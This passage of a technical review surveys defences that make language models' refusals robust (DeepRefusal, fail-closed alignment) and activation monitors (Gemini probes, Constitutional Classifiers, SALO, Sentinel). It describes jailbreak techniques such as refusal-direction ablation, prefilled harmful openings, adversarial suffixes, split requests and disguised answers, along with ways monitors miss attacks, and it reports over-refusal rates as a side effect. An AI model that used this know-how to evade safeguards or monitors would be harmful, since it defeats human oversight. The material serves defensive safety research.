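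Resistance to ablation appears suddenly between 0.3 and 0.5. At 0.3, the method removes the direction at only 9% of positions, so the model can probably still rely on it elsewhere. Over-refusal rises more steadily, and the model refuses almost half of the harmless requests when the direction is always missing. This may be because a model that can't use its main signal of harm has to refuse on weaker evidence.

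The two parts of the method protect against different attacks. When Xie and colleagues trained without the harmful openings, ablating the refusal direction still failed, but supplying the start of a harmful answer worked 83.7% of the time. When they trained with the openings but without ablation, supplying the start of an answer worked only 3.0% of the time, but ablating the direction worked 77.7% of the time. A model can therefore have a backup for its refusal direction and still fail to stop once a harmful answer has begun.

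Xie and colleagues also tried recomputing the direction during training, as ReFAT does, and found it much less effective. This comparison is doubtful because supplied openings succeeded 76.2% of the time against that version, far more often than against other versions trained on harmful openings. Something besides the choice of direction may have gone wrong.

In the reported tests, DeepRefusal cut attack success by about 95% across four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, but two results were much worse. CodeAttack still succeeded 73.5% of the time on Mistral, down from 86.5% before training, and ablating the refusal direction still worked 36.9% of the time on Llama 2. General knowledge hardly changed, but conversation quality scores fell in all four models, from 6.89 to 5.94 out of 10 in Llama 3. Ordinary refusal training on the same data also lowered these scores, so the ablation used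 in training isn't the only cause.

The over-refusal results are hard to interpret because the paper gives no rates for the original models. With DeepRefusal, rates ranged from 8.5% in Mistral to 30.5% in Gemma. DeepRefusal led to less over-refusal than refusal training on the same data in three models, but more in Gemma.

The same experiments show that testing with only one refusal direction can easily make a vulnerable model look safe. Xie and colleagues attacked models defended with circuit breakers, using two refusal directions separately, one computed from the defended model and one from the original. In Llama 3, the defended model's direction produced harmful answers 1.2% of the time and the original's 48.0%. In Llama 2, the defended model's direction produced them 66.0% of the time and the original's 7.9%.

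The paper probably overstates how much circuit breakers reduce Llama 3's general abilities. It reports that the model's score on school mathematics fell from 75.44% to 42.84% with circuit breakers, and attributes the drop to nonsense output. But the mathematics and knowledge scores listed for this model are identical to those for Mistral with circuit breakers, which suggests a copying error. Zou and colleagues found that Llama 3's average on six tests, including this one, fell only from 68.8% to 68.3%.

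### Removing every direction found so far

ReFAT and DeepRefusal could lead a model to replace one vulnerable direction with another. ReFAT removes the new direction once it appears, but then stops removing the old one, so the model can use the old one again. Coalson and Hong designed fail-closed alignment to prevent this by keeping every earlier direction out of use during training.

In each round, Coalson and Hong used Wollschläger and colleagues' gradient method to find the direction that then controlled refusal. They added it to a list, removed every listed direction from the activations, and trained the model until it refused harmful requests without those directions. They then searched the retrained model for a new direction in the next round. They ran ten rounds and kept the version that gave the fewest harmful answers on a separate set of 50 requests.

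Removing several directions one after another doesn't work if they overlap. Suppose the list contains $r_1 = (1, 0, 0)$ and $r_2 = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, and the activation is $h = (5, 5, 2)$. Removing $r_1$ leaves $(0, 5, 2)$. The projection on $r_2$ is then 4, and removing it leaves $(-2.4, 1.8, 2)$, which again has a component along $r_1$. The researchers therefore convert the list into directions at right angles that span the same space, and remove them together. If these are the columns of a matrix $Q_k$ after round $k$, the operation is

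$$\mathrm{MFA}_k(h) = h - Q_k Q_k^\top h$$

MFA stands for multi-feature ablation. In the example, the columns are $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$, and the operation leaves $(0, 0, 2)$, which has no component along either original direction. The software applies MFA at every layer and to every token of a harmful request.

The loss has one part for safety and one for usefulness:

$$L = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t};\, \mathrm{MFA}_k) \;+\; \lambda \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{original}}(\cdot \mid x', y'_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x', y'_{<t})\big)$$

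The first part makes a refusal $y$ to a harmful request $x$ more likely while the listed directions are missing. The second keeps the model's predictions on a harmless request $x'$ close to the original model's when no directions are removed. Without the second part, the model could lower the loss by refusing everything. When Coalson and Hong set $\lambda$ to 0 in Gemma 2 2B, compliance with harmless requests fell to 40.8%, from about 93% at their chosen value of 1.

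Each model trained on its own refusals and answers. For Gemma 2 2B, training on other models' replies made the defence less effective and increased over-refusal, perhaps because the model also learned their style.

### Fewer successful attacks, but more over-refusal

Coalson and Hong tested five models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 2 to 14 billion parameters. They attacked the models with suffixes, AutoDAN, PAIR, human-written templates, persuasive rewording, and a method that scrambles the order of a request's words. The following table shows the results averaged over the five models, with rates in per cent. The last column gives the number of forward and backward passes per update.

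| Training | Attack success, six attacks | Borderline harmless requests answered | Everyday requests answered | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 28.4 | 92.4 | 98.4 | – |
| Recovery training | 11.1 | 58.8 | 96.8 | 1 / 1 |
| CAT | 4.5 | 46.4 | 94.7 | 11 / 11 |
| LAT | 2.1 | 61.2 | 94.0 | 11 / 11 |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3 | 59.6 | 94.2 | 1 / 1 |
| Fail-closed alignment | 1.6 | 79.6 | 97.5 | 2 / 2 |

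Fail-closed alignment had the lowest average attack success rate, at 1.6%. Its lead over LAT was only 0.44 percentage points and could be due to chance (p = 0.051), but its leads over the other methods were statistically significant. Its clearer advantages over LAT are that its models remained more useful and each update took less computation.

Coalson and Hong report 88.5% compliance with harmless requests, which is the average of the two harmless-request columns. The separate figures show that over-refusal is still a problem. On borderline requests from XSTest, the share refused rose from 7.6% in the original models to 20.4% after training. Llama 2 changed most, from 28% to 54%, while Qwen 2.5 14B refused slightly fewer than before. Each model was tested on only 50 of these requests, so the results for individual models are rough. The training data included other XSTest requests, so the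 models may do worse on a different test of over-refusal.

Training only a small set of added weights, about 5% of the model's size, gave similar protection with less over-refusal. In Gemma 2 9B, average compliance with harmless requests rose from 86.1% to 94.4%. The researchers suggest that limiting how much the model can change may reduce side effects.

The method runs for ten rounds, so the number of passes per update understates the total compute it needs. In Gemma 2 2B, however, protection was close to its best after six or seven rounds, and using a quarter of the data raised the average attack success rate only from 1.1% to 2.2%.

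One failure of recovery training supports the case for backups. After this training, the word-scrambling attack on Gemma 2 9B reduced the signal along the refusal direction by 96% and succeeded 82% of the time, the same rate as before. Restoring the signal stopped the attack completely, while adding a random vector of the same size left the success rate at 80%. The comparison with a random vector makes this better evidence than the earlier restoration test by Yu and colleagues, although this test covers only one attack on one model.

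### Whether the learned directions are independent backups

The paper's claim of redundancy rests mainly on tests in Llama 3 8B. Coalson and Hong added each of the model's ten learned directions to the activations on everyday requests. Five of them cut compliance below 80%, and three cut it below 10%, so several directions can cause refusal on their own. They then removed the directions cumulatively on harmful requests, and even with all ten gone, the model gave harmful answers only 1% of the time.

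For comparison, they trained another version while removing only the latest direction in each round. It also learned five directions that cut compliance below 80%. But as they removed these directions cumulatively, harmful answers rose to 97%. As in the ordinary models described earlier, several refusal directions did not provide a reliable backup.

The result for the fully trained model is impressive, but it doesn't show that the ten directions back each other up. If the model still refuses with all ten removed, as the last round of training teaches it to, something other than those directions must be producing the refusal. To show that the directions are backups, researchers would have to disable this unidentified mechanism and test whether the directions still cause refusal at their normal strength.

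Measurements of the activations also suggest that only some of the ten directions have much effect in practice. On harmful requests, the first five had cosine similarities of 0.07 to 0.08 with the model's activations, compared with at most 0.03 on harmless ones. The last five were close to zero. Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds taught the model to refuse through non-linear mechanisms that a search for directions can't find.

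Jailbreaks weakened all five active directions. Suffixes reduced them by 10 to 15%, while AutoDAN and PAIR reduced the first two by 53 to 58% and the other three by 25 to 45%. The researchers conclude that enough directions always stay active to enforce refusal. The low attack success rates fit this explanation, but the unidentified mechanism could explain them just as well.

A more practical test is to look for a new weak point in the finished model. Coalson and Hong computed new refusal directions from four of the trained models, by difference in means and by gradient search, and ablated each one. The trained models then gave harmful answers 2.5% of the time on average, compared with about 75% for the original models. The highest rate was 17%, for gradient search on Llama 3, down from 93% in the original model. They removed only one new direction at a time, so these results don't cover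 an attacker who finds and removes several.

The researchers also looked for backups among individual neurons by switching off those that mattered for refusal but not for ordinary replies. Three of the four original models reached an attack success rate of 85% while losing less than 8% of their accuracy on ordinary tests. After fail-closed training, models typically lost about 19% of theirs before reaching that rate. The training had made refusal harder to remove without damaging the rest of the model, which is useful even if nobody can locate the backup exactly.

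### Attackers who know the defence

Published defences often look strong because their developers test them against attacks that already existed. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, adapted their attacks to each of 12 defences and used far more computing power. Developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, and none proved robust. The training-based defences tested were circuit breakers and two methods against prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document or web page take control of a model. ReFAT, DeepRefusal and fail-closed alignment have not yet been tested this way.

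Coalson and Hong ran the suffix, AutoDAN and PAIR attacks from scratch against every defended model, so the attacks could adjust to the model's replies. But they kept the standard settings and did not design an attack around the defence, such as one that searches for text that weakens all the learned directions together.

An average over six attacks also understates the risk, because an attacker can choose whichever works best. Against fail-closed alignment, the most successful attack worked between 1.5% and 4.0% of the time in four models. In Gemma 2 9B, the word-scrambling attack worked 21.5% of the time, while LAT stopped it completely.

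Attackers also succeed more often when they keep trying. When the researchers tried up to 7,200 random variations of each request, the defended Llama 2 eventually gave harmful answers to 14% of the requests and the defended Gemma 2 2B to 12%, down from 98% and 82% for the original models. These rates are still far above the 1.0% and 1.1% that the same two defended models averaged under the six attacks. On Gemma, DeepRefusal and LAT did slightly better than fail-closed alignment, at 8% and 10%.

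When attackers supplied the start of the answer, they succeeded at most 5.5% of the time against Gemma and Qwen models with fail-closed training, but on 83.5 to 87.5% of requests against Llama 3. Llama 3 had the lowest average success rate under the other attacks, at 0.5%, but its learned backups evidently did not help once the answer had begun. Coalson and Hong consider this a different kind of threat because the attacker must control part of the reply, and they suggest that some models also need training on harmful openings. Nobody has reported combining such training with fail-closed alignment, though the results for DeepRefusal suggest that it would help.

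None of these methods solves the problem of fine-tuning attacks that remove refusal from open models, and Xie and colleagues explicitly leave such attacks out of scope. Several mechanisms might slow an attacker down, but further training can change all of them at once.

### Newer and larger models

The largest model in any of these tests of direction-based training is Qwen 2.5 14B. Fail-closed alignment cut its average attack success rate from 28.5% to 1.1%, while CAT cut it to 1.0% and LAT to 0.6%. The advantage of fail-closed alignment here is that the model answered more borderline requests, 96% compared with 58% under CAT and 86% under LAT.

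Coalson and Hong also tested a newer model, Granite 4.1 8B, where DeepRefusal stopped slightly more attacks than fail-closed alignment. On average, attacks succeeded 0.7% of the time against DeepRefusal, 1.9% against fail-closed alignment and 46.0% against the original model. But the DeepRefusal version answered only 38% of the 50 harmless requests that looked dangerous, while the fail-closed version answered all of them. A ranking by attack success alone would favour DeepRefusal despite these refusals.

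Backups might be easier to build in larger models, which have longer activation vectors, but five models from different families can't show a trend with size. There is even less evidence from large models for varied refusal openings, which *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* proposes as a way to spread refusal over several directions that takes fewer resources.

A more serious gap is that Coalson and Hong tested only models without reasoning training. They warn that reasoning models may refuse through nonlinear mechanisms, so their method may not apply directly. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that a reasoning model's written reasoning largely determines whether it refuses. This kind of training might therefore have to damage the refusal signal throughout the reasoning, reducing performance on ordinary problems somewhat.

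## Monitors that read a model's internal signals

A developer can monitor a model's activations while it is in use and intervene when they indicate harm, instead of retraining the model to refuse more reliably. The monitor can act on a harm signal even when the model doesn't. Zhang and colleagues did this with a probe applied to a header inserted in the middle of an answer.

Monitors of this kind need very little compute because they reuse activations that the model has already computed. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* points out that having a second language model check every request can double the cost of running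 the first. Like any filter, though, a monitor can't stop someone who has downloaded the weights, because they can run the model without it.

### From activations to a single score

The developer first chooses which activations to read. Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash read one layer near the middle of the network, while Anthropic's read every layer. The developer then collects labelled examples and fits a probe that gives each token a score, positive if it detects harm and negative if it doesn't. The monitor has to combine these into a single score for the whole text, which is difficult when the text is long.

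Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, and ten consecutive ones contain a harmful request. Those ten score 6 each and the rest score −1. The average is −0.93, so the prompt looks harmless. Taking the highest score gives 6 and catches the request, but a harmless prompt with one stray token at 6 and the rest at −1 would get the same result. A compromise is to average every run of ten consecutive tokens and take the highest average. The harmful prompt still scores 6, while the harmless one scores −0.3.

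Google DeepMind tested such rules on requests for help with cyberattacks. It trained the probes on short prompts, then tried them on prompts of up to about a million tokens in which computer code surrounded a request. The table gives error rates in per cent.

| How the probe combines token scores | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Average weighted by learned attention | 87.9 | 0.0 |
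| Highest single-token scores | 0.0 | 44.0 |
| Highest weighted average over ten tokens | 3.0 | 1.2 |

An attention probe trained on long prompts also worked. It missed 1.3% of attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless prompts, but training it was 22 times as expensive. The choice of rule solved most of this problem without long training examples.

### Why a small false-alarm rate matters

The monitor flags a text when its score exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless requests. Google DeepMind chose its threshold by assigning a weight of 50 to flagging ordinary traffic, 5 to missing an attack, and 2 to flagging a harmless cybersecurity question. The probe it selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.7% of harmless cybersecurity questions. It missed 8.6% of short attacks and 26.3% of attacks spread over several turns.

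How many flags are correct depends on how common attacks are. If a share $\pi$ of requests are attacks, the probability that a flagged request is an attack is

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{d\,\pi}{d\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

where $d$ is the share of attacks that the monitor detects and $f$ is the share of harmless requests that it flags. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day and 100 of them are attacks. With the error rates above for short prompts, the monitor would catch about 91 attacks and flag about 7,000 harmless requests, so only about one flag in 78 would be correct. If the false-alarm rate fell to 0.05% with the same detection rate, there would be about 500 false alarms, and still only 15% of flags would be correct.

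Refusing every flagged request would therefore affect many more legitimate users than attackers. A common solution is a cascade, in which the probe passes flagged requests to a slower, more accurate classifier. If this classifier wrongly confirmed 5% of the 7,000 false alarms, the system would refuse 350 harmless requests instead of 7,000. The reduction would be smaller if both stages tended to misclassify the same requests.

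In Google DeepMind's version, the probe decides the clear cases, and requests that score between two thresholds go to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classifies them by reading the text. Sending about 8% of requests to Flash gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the uncertainty was large. This work informed the probes the company has deployed in public versions of Gemini.

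OpenAI also uses this kind of monitor. Its system card for GPT-5.6 describes "activation classifiers" for sensitive domains that can stop two of its models, Sol and Terra, partway through an unsafe answer. According to NeuralTrust, a security vendor, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it or let it resume. Users can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model, which reduces the harm from false alarms. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI presents these classifiers as an addition to trained refusals and to later investigation of suspicious use.

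### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of monitors in a commercial system. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which used two fine-tuned language models instead of probes, one to check the user's input and one to check the output as it appeared. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted content, such as explanations of school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as ways to acquire restricted chemicals. The researchers had a language model generate training examples from this list, then translated them, paraphrased them and combined them with known jailbreaks.

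The researchers mainly wanted to prevent universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on most questions in a dangerous domain. Building a complicated weapon takes many steps, so someone without expertise would need reliable answers to many questions. The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody had obtained answers to all ten that were at least half as detailed as an unrestricted model's answers.

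The test also showed that the surrounding software reacted too slowly, which limits the use of even an accurate monitor. Users could receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer, and this delay allowed one reported attack that looked like a universal jailbreak to succeed.

The prototype refused too many harmless requests, so the team built a more practical version. It refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. It increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that bug bounty participants found one universal jailbreak against the first generation.

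### Adding probes to the classifiers

Later tests found two weaknesses in the first version. Some attacks split a harmful request into pieces that looked harmless until the model reassembled them. Others made the model disguise its answer, for example by using harmless names for dangerous chemicals. An output classifier without access to the request could not link those names to the chemicals. These attacks often made the model less capable. One cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, while another cut it only to 49%, which suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

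Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier" that reads the request and answer together. It was harder to fool but needed 50% more compute. They then put a smaller classifier in front of it to handle the easy cases, and in the final system replaced that classifier with a linear probe.

The probe scores each token as the model writes, but the training labels apply to whole exchanges. If an answer begins with harmless remarks and ends with instructions for making a weapon, ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring the beginning as harmless. The researchers avoid this in two steps. They average the scores over the latest 16 tokens to get $\bar z_t$, so that one stray token can't trigger a flag. They then weight the loss at each token by

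$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

where the sum runs over the positions in the exchange, and $\tau$, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. If three positions have averaged scores of −4, −2 and 3, their weights are about 0.001, 0.007 and 0.992. Nearly all the training then comes from the third position. In a harmful exchange, the probe can treat the opening as harmless without a penalty. In a harmless one, a high score anywhere is penalised heavily, as it should be, because a single flag stops the answer.

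The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks by people whose data they had not used for training. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of a public set of conversations, 1.4% of attacks succeeded against a probe that read all layers of Claude Sonnet 4. Probes that read fewer layers did worse. The probe nearly matched a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the two worked better than combining two separate classifiers, probably because the probe and the classifier made less similar errors.

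In the final system, the probe reads every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passes suspicious ones to a classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5. The decision then uses both scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4, the result is $1.1 - 1.8 = -0.7$, so the classifier can cancel a false alarm from the probe. The probe sent about 5.5% of real traffic to the classifier during a month in which the system ran alongside the deployed model.

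The table compares the final system with its predecessors. Compute is relative to the older design with separate input and output classifiers. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Compute | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
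| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is the clearest improvement. The final system needs about an eighth of the compute of the earlier cascade, and Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1% to the compute used for Claude Opus 4 traffic. Some of the earlier savings came from newer classifier models and more efficient software, but most of the latest saving comes from using a probe to screen traffic.

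The final system refused 0.05% of traffic, about a third less than the 0.073% that the older design refused when the researchers tested it again. Anthropic's headline figure of an 87% reduction compares 0.05% with the 0.38% published in 2025. The final system also refused slightly more than the two intermediate ones. These rates count everything the system would refuse, including any real attacks, so the false-alarm rate may be a little lower.

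The evidence for greater robustness is also limited. People spent about 1,700 hours attacking the final system, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. But at the older design's rate of discovery, attackers would be expected to find only 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts. If discoveries were independent, they would have about a 12% chance of finding one or none even if the system were no more robust. The tests also used different guarded models, and the rewards and questions changed between some of them. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system without a probe, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

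### SALO, which follows refusal signals through a prompt

Anthropic argues that a model's internal representations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its output. But this depends on which representations a monitor reads. Arditi and colleagues found that an adversarial suffix can suppress the refusal signal at the last token, so a monitor that reads only that signal could miss the attack.

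In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for a signal that such a suffix can't remove. They patched activations from harmful requests into matching harmless ones, a few layers and tokens at a time, and recorded when the model refused. In two 3-billion-parameter models, the effect was usually strongest in the middle layers at the token just after the harmful word. In Llama 3.2 3B, patching three layers at that token caused refusal more than 60% of the time, compared with about 30% at the final token. With a six-token window, patching at the final position had the slightly larger effect, possibly because the window also included the earlier tokens.

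A token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones, so text added after a request can't change the activations at the request itself, even if it stops the model from refusing. This applies to suffixes and prefilled openings to the answer, but not to attacks that reword the request or put other text in front of it.

Their detector, SALO (Sparse Activation Localization Operator), is a small neural network that reads a range of middle layers at every token. It searches for patterns that span three layers and two, three or five tokens, and keeps the strongest match. The researchers trained it on about 5,500 prompts after removing those marked as jailbreaks. They set the threshold to flag 10% of the harmless requests in XSTest. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts detected, first by a linear probe and then by SALO.

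| Attack | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain harmful request) | 99.0 / 99.0 | 98.7 / 99.0 | 93.4 / 98.3 |
| Supplied opening to the answer | 96.5 / 99.4 | 68.1 / 99.4 | 87.3 / 98.8 |
| Adversarial suffix | 82.9 / 88.3 | 71.0 / 96.5 | 64.2 / 85.4 |
| AutoDAN | 99.2 / 98.8 | 32.0 / 98.8 | 98.8 / 100.0 |

SALO's advantage was large in Mistral and small in Qwen, where the linear probe already did well against everything except suffixes. Its success against AutoDAN is encouraging because the argument about token order doesn't guarantee it. Averaging over the prompt instead of keeping the strongest match reduced detection of AutoDAN in Llama from 100% to zero.

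As a baseline, Hu and colleagues also tested a plain refusal direction at the last token, which detected almost none of the suffix attacks. At the same threshold, it caught only 13% of plain harmful requests in Llama and 50% in Qwen, so its failure on suffixes is weak evidence of how better monitors that read the last token would perform.

A 10% false-alarm rate would be far too high for a public service. XSTest consists largely of harmless requests that look dangerous, so the rate on ordinary traffic should be much lower. The researchers expect it to be negligible but acknowledge that real traffic would need its own tests. Their detection rates all depend on this one threshold.

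SALO can also miss encoded requests, because it depends on the model recognising the harm. If the model never decodes the text, it can't give the harmful answer either. A request is more dangerous if the model decodes it only while writing its reply, because a monitor that reads just the prompt has finished by then. The researchers recommend decoding inputs first and combining SALO with other filters.

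### Sentinel, which chooses a reminder before the answer

A monitor doesn't have to block anything. Sentinel, the method that Weng and colleagues built on their study of attention and MLPs, uses internal signals to decide whether to add a reminder to the prompt. It computes a perception score $P$ for recognition of harm, from the attention outputs, and a decision score $D$ for the push towards refusal, from the MLPs:

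$$P = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}_P|}\sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}_P} \frac{s_\ell - \mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell}, \qquad D = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}_D|}\sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}_D} \mathrm{RWS}_\ell$$

Here $s_\ell$ is the output of a harm probe at layer $\ell$, and $\mu_\ell$ and $\sigma_\ell$ are its mean and standard deviation on the training data. RWS is the refusal writing score, and $\mathcal{L}_P$ and $\mathcal{L}_D$ are the layers chosen for each score.

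Plain harmful requests that the models refused scored high on both perception and decision, and ordinary requests scored low on both. ReNeLLM, an attack that wraps a request in another task, produced the lowest perception scores and succeeded most often. PAIR and AutoDAN left perception scores higher than ReNeLLM did but still lowered the decision score. Harmless requests that the models wrongly refused had higher perception scores than similar requests they answered, but lower scores than truly harmful requests.

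Sentinel uses the layer-by-layer values behind these scores to predict whether a request is harmful and whether the model is about to refuse it. It then adds a safety reminder, a reminder to be helpful, both, or neither. It does this after the model has read the request and before the model writes the first token of the answer.

The researchers tested this on jailbreaks that had succeeded, ordinary requests, and harmless requests that the models had refused. The results are percentages averaged over eight models.

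| Method | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Ordinary requests refused | Difficult harmless requests refused | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 96.0 | 0.0 | 88.7 | 61.6 |
| Safety reminder every time | 30.5 | 2.9 | 85.2 | 39.5 |
| Helpfulness reminder every time | 68.2 | 0.0 | 60.0 | 42.7 |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier | 26.6 | 1.1 | 92.5 | 40.1 |
| Sentinel, perception only | 39.9 | 0.0 | 74.3 | 38.1 |
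| Sentinel, decision only | 37.2 | 0.3 | 67.5 | 35.0 |
| Sentinel, both | 35.2 | 0.1 | 55.7 | 30.3 |

Using both signals works better, which supports treating recognition and refusal as separate steps. But most of Sentinel's advantage over a constant safety reminder comes from reducing over-refusal, and slightly more jailbreaks succeed with Sentinel than with the reminder. The comparison with Llama Guard is uneven because a filter that can only block requests can't stop the model from refusing harmless ones. The average also gives equal weight to three very different errors. A company that cares mainly about weapons would probably prefer the constant reminder or the filter. Even with Sentinel, more than a third of these jailbreaks worked.

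When splitting their data for training and testing, the researchers kept different versions of the same request in the same set. This stops Sentinel from memorising individual requests, but doesn't test how well it handles a kind of attack missing from its training data.

### How monitors fail

A probe learns whatever feature separates the harmful training examples from the harmless ones, and that feature may not be harmfulness. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes on the harmless requests in XSTest and found false-alarm rates of 40 to 80%. The probes responded partly to alarming words and to how instructions were phrased. They did well on prompts like those in their training data and much worse on other kinds, whether they read the first, middle or last layer.

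Better training data can reduce this problem but may not remove it. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) compares harmful and harmless requests on the same topic and with similar phrasing. A probe can score the harmful request in each pair higher than the harmless one while scores still overlap across topics. Suppose the harmful and harmless requests score 3 and 1 in one pair, and 7 and 5 in another. Any threshold low enough to catch the harmful request that scores 3 also flags the harmless request that scores 5, so no single threshold works for both pairs. This is a particular problem in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders ask about the same weaknesses.

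Monitors can also fail when attacks come in new formats. Google DeepMind's plain averaging probe missed only 14% of short, direct attacks, but it missed 70% of known jailbreaks and nearly every attack in long prompts. The probe that Google DeepMind selected missed 3% of the attacks in long prompts and 2% of the jailbreaks, but it still missed 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. An attacker who can test a monitor can also search for wording that evades it, and Google DeepMind found that its techniques didn't significantly reduce the success of such adaptive attacks.

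Separate guard classifiers also have weaknesses, because they too are neural networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examines four small classifiers from the BERT family, which read text but don't write answers. It uses activation patching to trace the effect of adversarial suffixes to a small set of neurons in early MLPs. These neurons responded to the suffix, and attention then carried the misleading signal to the rest of the text. Separately generated suffixes relied on many of the same neurons, so the attacks exploited a shared shortcut.

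The researchers used what they learned about these neurons to write readable examples that also misled NemoGuard monitors roughly ten times as large. A bigger guard model can therefore rely on the same shortcuts as a smaller one. This gives developers a reason to combine monitors that make different mistakes, as Anthropic does with its probe and classifier, and to check that an attack on one doesn't also work on the other.
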